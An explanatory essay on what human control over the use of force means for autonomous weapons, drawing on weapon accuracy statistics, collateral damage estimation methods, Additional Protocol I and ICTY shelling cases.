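# Human control over the use of force when the effects of weapons are uncertain

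## What does human control over the use of force mean?

Human control over the use of force is the principle that people should decide when a military uses its weapons and against whom, and should answer for the result. Governments, armed forces and campaign groups have argued about it since about 2013, when autonomous weapons became a subject of diplomacy. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Almost everyone in the debate accepts the principle, but they disagree about how much it requires, partly because they use the word "control" for several things.

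In an ordinary strike with no autonomy, a commander might watch a video feed of a truck that intelligence officers have linked to a mortar team, and order an aircrew to fire a missile at it. During the perhaps half a minute the missile takes to arrive, the truck may pull away or a cyclist may come round the corner. The missile may land some metres to one side. Even if it hits the truck directly, the commander can't be sure beforehand how far the fragments will travel or whether the truck is carrying ammunition. In what sense does the commander control the outcome?

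### Control over what

Control may mean control of the platform that carries the weapon (the aircraft or launcher), the moment of firing, the choice of target, or the weapon's effects. Here the crew steers the aircraft and controls when the weapon is fired, and the commander chose the target. The commander also has some control over what the explosion does to the truck and to anyone near it, but this control is much weaker.

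In a strike like this one, people have all four kinds of control, but with some weapons that armies already own, they have only some of them. The British campaign group Article 36 described one such weapon in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats. A gun crew fires a sensor-fused shell over an area that the commander has picked. The shell's sensors search that area for a signal such as the heat of a vehicle engine, and the shell strikes the first object that matches. The crew controls the gun and when it fires, and the commander limits the effects by fixing the area. But nobody chooses the particular vehicle, so the shell could strike a tractor or a school bus, which also have warm engines.

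*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes a different case, in which a fighter pilot fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot chooses the target, but from sensor data alone and perhaps in seconds, and a computer then steers the missile.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to call for human control without saying what humans should control. Some meant weapon systems, some meant the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and some meant individual attacks. People who all demand human control can therefore want quite different rules.

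### Absolute control, direct control and control over effects

Control varies in strength as well as in what is controlled. Absolute control would mean determining every effect of a weapon with certainty, which no weapon allows. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, made this point in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. She argued that weapons, from slings and longbows to nuclear weapons, leave their users' physical control on release. Engineers can reduce the uncertainty about what a weapon does next, but they can still offer only probabilities.

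Two bodies have come close to demanding absolute control. The Holy See told a meeting of states in 2015 that it is immoral to use "a weapon the behavior of which we cannot completely control" (quoted in Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, 2016). The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who favour a ban, proposed in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre replied that a strict reading of this proposal would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult.

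That reply seems right about the committee's wording. The Holy See's sentence is harder to classify because it concerns the weapon's behaviour, and a weapon can behave exactly as its designers intended and still have effects nobody wanted. UNIDIR drew this distinction in 2014 when it noted that an action may be predictable while its results in a particular environment are surprising. So even a weapon that passed the Holy See's test would not be under absolute control.

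Direct control means human action or supervision while the weapon is selecting and engaging targets. The crew in the example has some direct control if a data link lets them steer the missile away from the cyclist, but a soldier who has just fired a mortar has none. Researchers disagree about whether human control must include direct control. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that it need not, because people can also establish control beforehand by setting parameters of use, limiting where they deploy a system, and tying each deployment to a discrete human decision.

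Control over effects is the ability to anticipate and limit what a use of force will do, within bounds set in advance. The commander with the truck can have this control by asking for a smaller warhead, waiting until the truck has left the village, or refusing the shot because the street is busy. These choices give the commander good reason to say that the damage will very probably stay inside a certain radius and that the school is outside it, even though the commander cannot determine where each fragment will go.

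### The law, the weapons and the Geneva talks

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, apply to attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These rules bind people, who must apply them with the information they have, so the law already presupposes decisions under uncertainty.

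The definition of an autonomous weapon given above follows the one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, which is frequently used, according to *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Musco Eklund, 2020). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines these weapons by the absence of human intervention in selecting and attacking targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) makes clear that this definition deliberately includes some weapons already in service, such as guns that shoot down incoming rockets over military bases. A commander decides when to switch such a gun on and can switch it off, but the system picks out each rocket. People worry that extending this arrangement puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and its consequences, in the words of SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm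 peace research institute.

States discuss human control over the use of force mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (the CCW expert group), which began work in 2017. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* by the Lausanne law professor Andreas Ziegler (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

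### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, conceded in the House of Lords that the results of a fully autonomous system "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level". He evidently saw no contradiction between this and his assurance, later in the same answer, that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control."

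Article 36 thought the promise was too loose. It replied with *Killer Robots* (2013), published on 23 April, the day the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (*Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). The group compared the minister's words with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" for an unmanned aircraft to fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 also pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. If that counts as human control, every weapon is under human control and the promise rules out none.

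Article 36 therefore asked for a stronger standard, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted the information about effects to cover longer-term ones, but it did not ask for that information to be complete.

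The phrase "meaningful human control" was partly a diplomatic device. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined it, and Roff recalls in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that he privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. Article 36 was fairly open about this in public too, presenting the phrase as a way to structure a debate. Horowitz and Scharre worried that without a definition it would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase and only move the argument on to the meaning of "meaningful". Their complaint was fair, and to some extent this happened. But UNIDIR noted that states have long accepted treaty terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

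### The two premises

The clearest statement of the idea is Roff and Moyes's April 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva delegates, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer gives an indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

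Neither premise mentions or requires certainty. The first requires human involvement. Article 36's 2013 memorandum described the extreme case of a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting back to anyone, which is plainly not the situation of the commander watching the truck. The second premise concerns what a person understands when acting. If the person at the button presses it a hundred times with no idea what the shots will do, there is no control in Roff and Moyes's sense, even if, through luck or good engineering, every shot hits a lawful target and harms nobody else.

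Suppose the commander has studied the truck, the street and the missile, and has judged the risk to bystanders acceptable, but a fin fails in flight. The commander still exercised control, even though the outcome was bad. The case would be different if that type of missile's fins often failed, because reliability is among the things Roff and Moyes ask for. In their account of control in battle, a commander weighs what she expects from a weapon against "the risks of unwanted outcomes" and accepts those risks up to some threshold. This assumes that she is uncertain of the outcome.

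What the premises leave open is how much understanding is enough. They set a floor, and a rather low one, since nearly everything armies do lies somewhere between the ignorant button-presser and the well-briefed commander. The two papers that Moyes helped to write for the 2016 meeting, the one with Roff and Article 36 (2016), *Key elements of meaningful human control*, try to fill the space with four elements:

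- Technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that practical users can understand how it works and it fails without causing the outcomes they most want to avoid.
- Accurate information for the user about the weapon, the surroundings in which it will operate and the result the user wants from it.
- A person who judges and acts while that information is still current, with some means of stepping in afterwards.
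- Accountability to a certain standard, which reaches beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

On this account, control means carrying a commander's intent through to a result, and predictability links the two. Predictability is a matter of degree, and Article 36 says that users of weapons already "accept degrees of uncertainty about the actual effects". Much of the later debate builds on its further claim that, in any given environment, the larger the area in which a weapon operates on its own, and the longer it does so, the less predictable the result and the weaker the control. People may wander into the area, or the commander's purpose may change after launch. The comparison holds only between environments of similar complexity, so a large patch of open sea may be easier to understand than a few streets.

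Article 36 could not say how large an area is too large for a single attack. The group accepted that a weapon might reasonably strike several vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knew about. But as the same vehicles are spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about it, until at some point no one could seriously claim to have judged the attack. Existing law does not specify that point because it sets no limit on the size of a single "attack". This is why the group insisted on human control over individual attacks. If autonomy allowed armies to call a whole day of finding and striking targets one attack, a single human decision at the start of the day would cover every strike.

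### Other words for the same thing

The ICRC found that by 2016 government experts broadly agreed that human control must be "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective", but were much less clear about what kind or degree of control was needed. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", where judgement means the person's decision and control means the way it is carried out. Britain later settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase quoted in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, and drafts in the Geneva talks refer to context-appropriate human judgement and control. Article 36 defended "meaningful" partly because "effective" and "sufficient" are driven by outcomes, but conceded that any of these words is vague until someone specifies which elements of control it requires. Roff compared the American phrase with "meaningful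 human control" for the Geneva delegates in December 2016 and concluded that the two meant essentially the same thing.

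## How uncertain are the effects of ordinary weapons?

The commander who ordered the strike on the truck could be wrong about its effects in at least six ways, and most strikes with ordinary weapons involve the same six uncertainties. Armies have measured some of these well enough to account for them in planning, but can only guess at others.

Uncertainty begins before anyone fires, because the person who chooses the aimpoint may have the target's position slightly wrong. American planners call this target location error and express it as the radius around the given coordinates that contains the true position 90% of the time. If the coordinates are 15 metres off, a missile that flies to them perfectly will still miss the target by 15 metres.

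Rounds also scatter in flight. Two shells fired from the same gun with the same aim land in different places, because the wind shifts and each propellant charge burns slightly differently. Guidance removes much of this scatter, but not all of it.

A round's fuze has to set off the warhead at the right moment, but it may fire early, late or not at all. A dud leaves live explosive on the ground, where someone may find it. To protect bystanders, planners sometimes choose a delay fuze, which lets the bomb bury itself before it explodes so that the earth absorbs most of the fragments. If that fuze goes off at the surface, the fragments fly across ground that the planners thought was safe.

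Even a perfect hit with a working fuze produces blast and fragments that nobody can predict exactly. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction for targeting staff, reports that in weapon tests most of the lethal effects occurred in the warhead's direction of travel. The standard danger distances assume soft soil and rolling terrain, and the danger can reach significantly farther on flat open ground. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has characterised the debris that blast throws out of buildings, although troops have found it to be a significant hazard. Planners also cannot consistently predict secondary explosions, such as the one that would follow if the truck were full of ammunition.

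The scene can also change while the weapon is in the air. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 300 metres in half a minute. If the missile tracks the truck, it will explode wherever the truck has got to, perhaps next to a bus stop. If the missile flies to fixed coordinates, it will hit a stretch of road that the truck has left and somebody else may have entered.

Finally, the commander may not know who is at the target. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces made a precision attack on the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which they had targeted as a command post. *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, by the air power historian Hallion, reports that the attack killed several hundred people who were using the bunker as a shelter. Better aim would not have saved them, because the bunker was the intended target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most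 incidents of collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property) result from misidentifying the target. A weapon that selects its own targets adds a new way for that to happen.

### Circular error probable

Engineers understand scatter better than any of the other sources. Their usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the rounds fall. Taub and Thomas (1983), in *Confidence Intervals for CEP When the Errors Are Elliptical Normal*, a US Navy report, set out the mathematics for the simplest case, a circular normal spread. In this case a round's error in range and its error to the side are independent, both average zero, and both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ. The chance that a round lands within a distance r of the centre is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting this to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ,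 and writing the formula in terms of CEP gives

P(within r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

If a weapon has a CEP of 10 metres, half its rounds land within 10 metres of the aimpoint. At 20 metres, the ratio r/CEP is 2 and its square is 4, so the share landing farther out is 2^(−4), or one in 16 (about 6%). At 30 metres, the share is 2^(−9), or one in 512 (about 0.2%). Very few rounds therefore land as far out as a person standing 30 metres from the aimpoint, although their fragments travel farther.

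The formula describes rounds that work, not gross failures such as a jammed fin, a lost guidance signal or a mistyped coordinate. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), for example, is a tail kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives a CEP of 5 metres or less when the bomb has a GPS signal and 30 metres or less when it doesn't. With a CEP of 5 metres, the formula predicts a miss of more than 30 metres about once in 69 billion drops. But if an enemy jams the signal and the CEP rises to 30 metres, half the bombs will miss by more than that. Testers dropped over 450 of these bombs in 1998 and 1999 and recorded a system reliability of 95%, so roughly one in twenty failed in some way. Not every failure sends a bomb far off target, but when one does land far away, a failure is a much more likely cause than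 the ordinary scatter the formula describes.

Rounds often scatter more along the line of flight than across it, which gives an oval pattern. Taub and Thomas warn that applying circular methods to an oval spread can cause serious errors. They also centre the circle on the average point of impact rather than on the target. If a badly adjusted sight shifts every round 50 metres to the left, the CEP may still be small even though the whole cluster is 50 metres from where it should be.

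Testers have to estimate the CEP from test firings, which cost money. In Taub and Thomas's example of ten hypothetical shots, the estimated CEP is about 116 feet, with a 95% confidence interval of 88 to 167 feet. This range leaves the share of far misses very uncertain. Under the formula, 6% of rounds land beyond 231 feet, twice the estimated CEP. That share would be under 1% if the true CEP were at the low end of the interval, and about 26% if it were at the high end.

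### Bombing accuracy since the Second World War

Before the United States entered the Second World War, a small number of its bomber crews were so accurate on the target range that people spoke of "pickle barrel" bombing. Over Europe, crews faced cloud, smoke screens, fighters and anti-aircraft fire. They also had to bomb in formation, which meant that many bombs inevitably fell outside a small target. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) of the aiming point. The share reached 70% in the best month, February 1945. Hallion puts the share at 7% for the US Eighth Air Force in the autumn of 1944.

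American planners tried to allow for combat conditions but still underestimated how widely bombs would scatter. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the 1942 US air war plan, drew on early raids over occupied Europe in which the average error ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. The planners expected a long-run average of 1,000 feet, about one and a half times the error in target practice. Under the circular formula, an average error of 1,000 feet would put slightly more than half the bombs within that distance of the aiming point. The Survey's figure of 20% implies that the bombs scattered nearly twice as widely as the planners expected.

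Hallion compares what it took in three wars to have a 90% chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target, about the size of a large house with its garden, with unguided 2,000-pound bombs dropped from medium altitude.

| War | CEP (feet) | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second World War | 3,300 | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 | 176 | 44 |

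Guidance made bombs much more accurate. The US Air Force first field-tested laser-guided bombs in 1968, and even the early ones had an average error of less than 20 feet. The JDAM's figure of 5 metres, or about 16 feet, is roughly a two-hundredth of the wartime figure in the table. According to Hallion, a Gulf War aircraft with two laser-guided bombs could do to a power station what had taken 108 bombers and 648 bombs in the 1940s.

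Commanders have used greater accuracy both to reduce the danger to bystanders and to attack targets that were previously off limits, so the improvement does not mean that civilians near a target became two hundred times safer. Hallion argues that precision gave political leaders the freedom to use force closer to civilians than ever before, and he regards this as one of its great advantages. The coalition bombed the middle of Baghdad in 1991 because its leaders trusted the weapons. A family living beside a ministry may therefore be at risk from a guided bomb where nobody would have dared to drop an unguided one.

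### From a spread to a planning radius

Armed forces use collateral damage estimation to work out how far from a target civilians would be in danger. In the American method, planners start with the weapon's delivery error, expressed as the radius that contains 90% of impacts. For a weapon with a CEP of 10 metres, this radius is about 18 metres. Planners combine this radius with the target location error by squaring both, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the location error is 10 metres, the total error is about 21 metres.

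The specialists who prepare the planning tables combine this total error with the distance at which the warhead is dangerous to get the collateral effects radius, which they round up for safety. Planners measure that radius from the aimpoint or from the edge of the target. The estimate is "low" if no civilians or protected buildings lie inside. Otherwise it is "high", and the planners have to do a finer analysis or choose another way to attack.

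The radius depends on what counts as dangerous. For the first three of the method's five levels, it is the distance beyond which a standing, unprotected person in a summer-weight uniform on open rolling ground has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. If ten people were standing at the edge of the radius, one of them might well be seriously wounded in a strike that the planners had correctly rated "low". The risk falls with distance, so people well beyond the radius are much safer.

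The levels run from crude to detailed. At the first, planners use a single radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If nothing protected lies inside it, they need no further restrictions. At the second level they use figures for guided weapons in general, and at the third, figures for the particular weapon and method of attack. At the fourth, the crew must set the warhead to explode inside the target building or below ground. The threshold also changes to less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings, because planners assume that the people at risk are indoors. At the fifth level, planners estimate how many civilians the attack will injure or kill. If the number exceeds a limit in the rules of engagement, a more senior authority has to decide.

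For a moving target such as the truck, planners can instead draw the radius around the school and the houses along the truck's likely route. They then ask whether they can be reasonably confident that the truck will be outside all the circles when the missile explodes. The answer depends on the truck's speed, the missile's flight time and the delay between permission to fire and launch.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a collateral damage estimate should not be the only reason for holding fire on a lawful military target. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as an aid to decisions, not a restrictive framework. *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* concludes that the American process dramatically reduces collateral damage when forces follow it, but that they cannot always do so in combat. When time is short, an aircrew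 or forward observer may make a quicker, rougher estimate, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "a degraded mode".

### Uncertainty that nobody has measured

The Joint Chiefs list what the American method leaves out, including weapon malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, secondary explosions and any civilians whose presence planners cannot predict, such as people walking down the street or driving past. The estimate therefore excludes the cyclist in the example. A "low" rating means that, if everything works, the strike is unlikely to hurt the people the planners know about.

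These omissions differ in kind from scatter. Testers who have dropped a type of bomb hundreds of times know roughly how its misses are distributed, and a commander can reduce the risk by adding distance. Nobody has a comparable distribution for whether a cyclist will come round this corner in the next thirty seconds. The commander can watch the street for longer, wait for nightfall or refuse the shot. Each may reduce the risk, but no one can say by how much.

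Some of this uncertainty can be measured in principle. Planners study the "pattern of life" around a target, meaning who comes and goes and at what hours. To estimate casualties, they use tables of how many people typically occupy a kind of building by day and by night. These averages help, but planners could not have learned about the families at Al Firdos from the average occupancy of a command bunker. Militaries could also count failures and compare their estimates with the results of strikes, which would show whether the method is biased. Defense Daily quoted a suggestion that the United States recalibrate its process if it systematically underestimated civilian casualties.

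A measured distribution can also stop applying when conditions change. American bomber crews earned their practice scores in conditions that they hardly ever met over Germany. A GPS-guided bomb's accuracy figure of 5 metres no longer applies once somebody jams the signal. This kind of error is harder to notice than ignorance because the commander still has a precise number. To guard against this, the Joint Chiefs require analysts to tell the commander what assumptions and uncertainties lie behind the measures they have used to reduce the expected damage. This requirement seems right, as long as the commander has time to hear the explanation.

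### Does accepted practice set the standard?

Horowitz and Scharre based their 2015 account of meaningful human control on the fact that the effects of all weapons are uncertain to some degree. They argued that a definition is impractical and unlikely to be adopted if it rules out weapons that armies use today without controversy, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. Their example was the robot arms committee's proposal, whose requirements even a catapult would not meet. They added that such a rule does little to identify what is new in autonomous weapons.

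They therefore drew three elements of human control from how people use weapons now. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have sufficient information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. A missile that nobody can recall after launch can meet all three, because a trained crew understands its behavior and limits. The second element requires "sufficient" information, which a commander with a sound collateral damage estimate could have without knowing where each fragment will go.

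This is a very strong argument against demanding certainty. It is a poorer guide to how much control is enough, because armies have long accepted some very badly controlled practices. The American crews of 1944 were trained and made conscious decisions, yet most of their bombs landed more than 1,000 feet from the aiming point. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians. Inaccuracy explains only part of that number, since the British deliberately attacked whole cities. Hallion observes that a single raid could then kill tens of thousands of people without significant moral outcry, but war crimes judges have since treated firing inaccurate rockets into a city as an indiscriminate attack.

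CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that published the primer, told states at a meeting in Geneva in April that its elements described how people control weapons that are not autonomous. It left open whether states should adopt the concept.

For much of the twentieth century armies routinely laid anti-personnel mines, so anyone who had defined human control in 1960 to fit the weapons in general use would have had to allow them. A 1997 treaty bans these mines, and a 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area. More than a hundred states have joined each treaty, though the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

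Horowitz and Scharre could reply that they were talking about weapons used "without controversy", and that mines were extremely controversial by the 1990s. But then the answer depends on when someone asks. By this standard, a campaigner who said in 1960 that mines were badly controlled would have been wrong then and right thirty years later, although the mines had not changed.

The three elements are stronger than the argument that leads to them. A soldier who lays a mine acts deliberately and knows exactly how it works, but does not know who will step on it five years later. The mine seems to fail the second element, because the soldier is unlikely to have enough information to ensure that the explosion will be lawful. Cluster munitions are a closer case, because planners can calculate how widely the bomblets will spread, and the American tables include the worst-case pattern. Bomblets that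 fail to explode are a worse problem, since they lie in a field until a farmer or a child finds them. The Joint Chiefs do not take the estimate for these weapons beyond the third level, partly because of the greater risk of unexploded ordnance. Planners can use tests to estimate how many bomblets will fail to explode, but not whom those bomblets will hurt or when.

The two bans do not show that states object to uncertainty as such. The states that joined them kept their unguided artillery, which scatters far more widely than a guided bomb, but gave up weapons that keep killing people long after the user has stopped knowing anything about the place. On the practical point, Horowitz and Scharre were at least partly right, because the major military powers that wanted to keep these weapons stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing a Russian attack, also moved to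 leave the mine treaty.

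## What does the law require if it does not require certainty?

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under these rules, the commander about to fire at the truck must use reasonable foresight and take care to spare civilians, but she does not have to be right about the outcome.

The states that negotiated the treaty knew that they were accepting some civilian deaths. Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, recounts that Romania, Iraq, Poland and others opposed any rule of proportionality. They argued that a ban on "excessive" civilian deaths would in effect permit the rest. Other delegations replied that soldiers and civilians are often so mixed together that no army would obey a ban on all incidental harm. An ICRC representative told the conference that the ideal was no civilian losses,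 but that an impracticable rule would damage the law's credibility. He offered a limited rule "the advantage of which was that it could be observed". The conference accepted the rule once the parties agreed to tie it to a list of precautions.

According to an ICRC report on proportionality, incidental harm to civilians can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. The United States never joined the Protocol, but the ICRC treats the rules on attacks as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

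### The wording of Additional Protocol I

Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The last five words narrow the rule, which might otherwise prohibit any weapon that throws fragments unpredictably. The Protocol requires attackers to aim at military objectives and to keep civilian harm from being excessive, and a commander can do both with a weapon that scatters somewhat. An infectious disease released in a city would fail the test because nobody could confine it to soldiers.

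The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, distinguishes whether a weapon is lawful from whether an attack is lawful. A weapon must be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances; otherwise, the law prohibits it altogether. An attack with a weapon that meets this requirement can still be indiscriminate if the user can't direct the weapon or limit its effects in the place where she uses it.

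Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both verbs refer to expectations before the attack, so a commander who fires at one soldier in a crowded market has broken the rule even if the warhead fails to explode. As the ICRC reads the article, attackers must consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing its power supply. They must also assess the advantage realistically and exclude speculative gains.

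The article contains no fixed ratio, but the legal scholar Luigi Daniele has argued for something close to one. In his view, harm stops being "incidental" when the attacker expects to affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives. On this reading, a commander could never destroy one truck if she expected two bystanders to die. Sari replies that "incidental" means undesired, not smaller, and that Daniele's reading contradicts what states do.

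Article 57 obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A commander with a drone overhead and ten minutes to spare therefore has to do more than a platoon leader under mortar fire. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that the person is one. Quéguiner argues in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the precautions are obligatory standards of conduct, so an army can breach them even if it hurts no one.

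Under Article 57, attackers must also call off or pause an attack once it becomes clear that they are aiming at something civilian, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty matters only while somebody can still learn something new and act on it. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck while the crew can still steer the missile into a field, they must do so. A mortar crew can't recall a shell, but the ICRC adds that attackers can't excuse themselves by pointing to the limits of the weapon they chose. If they could feasibly have used another weapon that left time to intervene, the rule on precautions may have required them to use it.

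Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers have to forecast how the weapon will perform, because nobody has yet used it in battle. The ICRC says that they must be able to anticipate how the weapon will operate, and must review it again if its functioning changes, for example because machine learning has altered how it selects targets.

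Article 36 sets no minimum number of test firings and no maximum failure rate. A state could therefore approve a weapon after ten shots, which may leave its accuracy very uncertain, as Taub and Thomas's example showed. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos (2016), in *Autonomy and uncertainty*, objected to debates about an ideal autonomous weapon that obeys every rule. A lawyer can only respond to such a weapon with "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". They thought lawyers should first ask whether the law sets any standards for design, testing, verification and authorisation, and suspected that this question would expose deeper problems. Their objection is a good one, since a commander can hardly foresee the effects of a weapon that nobody tested properly.

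### What the commander knew at the time

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated from Finland through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. Rendulic believed that Soviet troops were close behind, so he ordered his men to force out the inhabitants and destroy their houses to deny the pursuers shelter. The pursuit did not come. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later accepted that the destruction could well look unnecessary in retrospect. But it held that it had to assess the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time", and acquitted him on that charge. It convicted him of other crimes and sentenced him to twenty years in prison.

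The Rendulic rule protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but on its own it might also protect one who made no effort to find out the facts. The reasonable commander test largely prevents this by comparing the decision with the one a competent officer could have made from the same information.

The best-known formulation comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps besieged Sarajevo. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges imagined a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made sensible use of what there was to know, and asked whether that person could have foreseen that the attack would cause excessive civilian casualties. They noted that the treaty refers to expected harm, not actual damage, and cited a German declaration that nobody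 should judge such decisions with hindsight.

In June 1993 two mortar shells hit a football tournament in Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo. The judges considered what an attacker would have expected from shelling a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children. They found that the attack had clearly been expected to cause excessive harm, even though half the victims were soldiers and it might have seemed proportionate from the casualties alone.

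A commander is judged on the information she had, but she can't improve her legal position by avoiding information. The ICRC holds that attackers must do everything feasible to gather the information they need for a meaningful assessment, and must keep that assessment current up to the launch. Suppose that, before the Al Firdos strike, a surveillance team had watched families carry bedding into the bunker every evening, and nobody had asked the team what it had seen. The planners would have a poor defence, even if they honestly believed the bunker held only officers.

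### How much inaccuracy is too much?

The ICTY had to decide in two cases whether fire was too inaccurate to be lawful. Both arose from the fighting over Krajina, a region of Croatia where Serbs had declared their own republic. The republic's president, Milan Martić, faced charges of ordering the shelling of Zagreb with Orkan rockets on 2 and 3 May 1995. The rockets killed seven people and wounded more than 200. The ICRC's *Rule 61 Decision* reprints an early ruling in the case.

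The Orkan is an unguided rocket. The trial judges found that each one carried 288 bomblets, each containing 420 pellets. The rocket released its bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they came down over about two hectares. At the maximum range of 50 kilometres, the release point could be off by about 1,000 metres in any direction, and Martić's men fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away. A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers 314 hectares. If the release points were spread evenly across that circle, the bomblets would cover any particular building about once in 160 shots.

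The judges concluded in 2007 that the Orkan could not hit specific targets at that range, so it made no difference whether Zagreb contained any military targets. They called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon and convicted Martić. It isn't entirely clear whether they meant to condemn the rocket itself or only this use of it. Their reasons depend on the range and the crowded city, so firing the same rocket at tanks in open country from much closer might well be lawful.

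*Unacceptable Risk* (2015), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, discusses the case under the heading "An indiscriminate weapon with predictable effects". Anyone who knew the Orkan's characteristics could have predicted that its bomblets would fall across the city more or less at random, and Martić was at fault for firing it anyway.

Three months later, the Croatian army retook Krajina and shelled the town of Knin and three others. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, the trial chamber found that 600 shells hit Knin on 4 August and 300 more were fired the next day. To decide which shells had been aimed at military targets, the judges treated any that fell within 200 metres of such a target as an acceptable miss. A considerable number had hit civilian buildings or areas, and the chamber concluded in 2011 that the shelling was indiscriminate. It sentenced the Croatian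 commander, Ante Gotovina, to 24 years and convicted a second general, Mladen Markač.

The appeals chamber acquitted both men in November 2012. All five judges agreed that the trial chamber had erred in deriving its 200-metre standard, because it had not explained the figure and no evidence supported it. The trial chamber had also applied the same radius to guns and rocket launchers firing from different distances.

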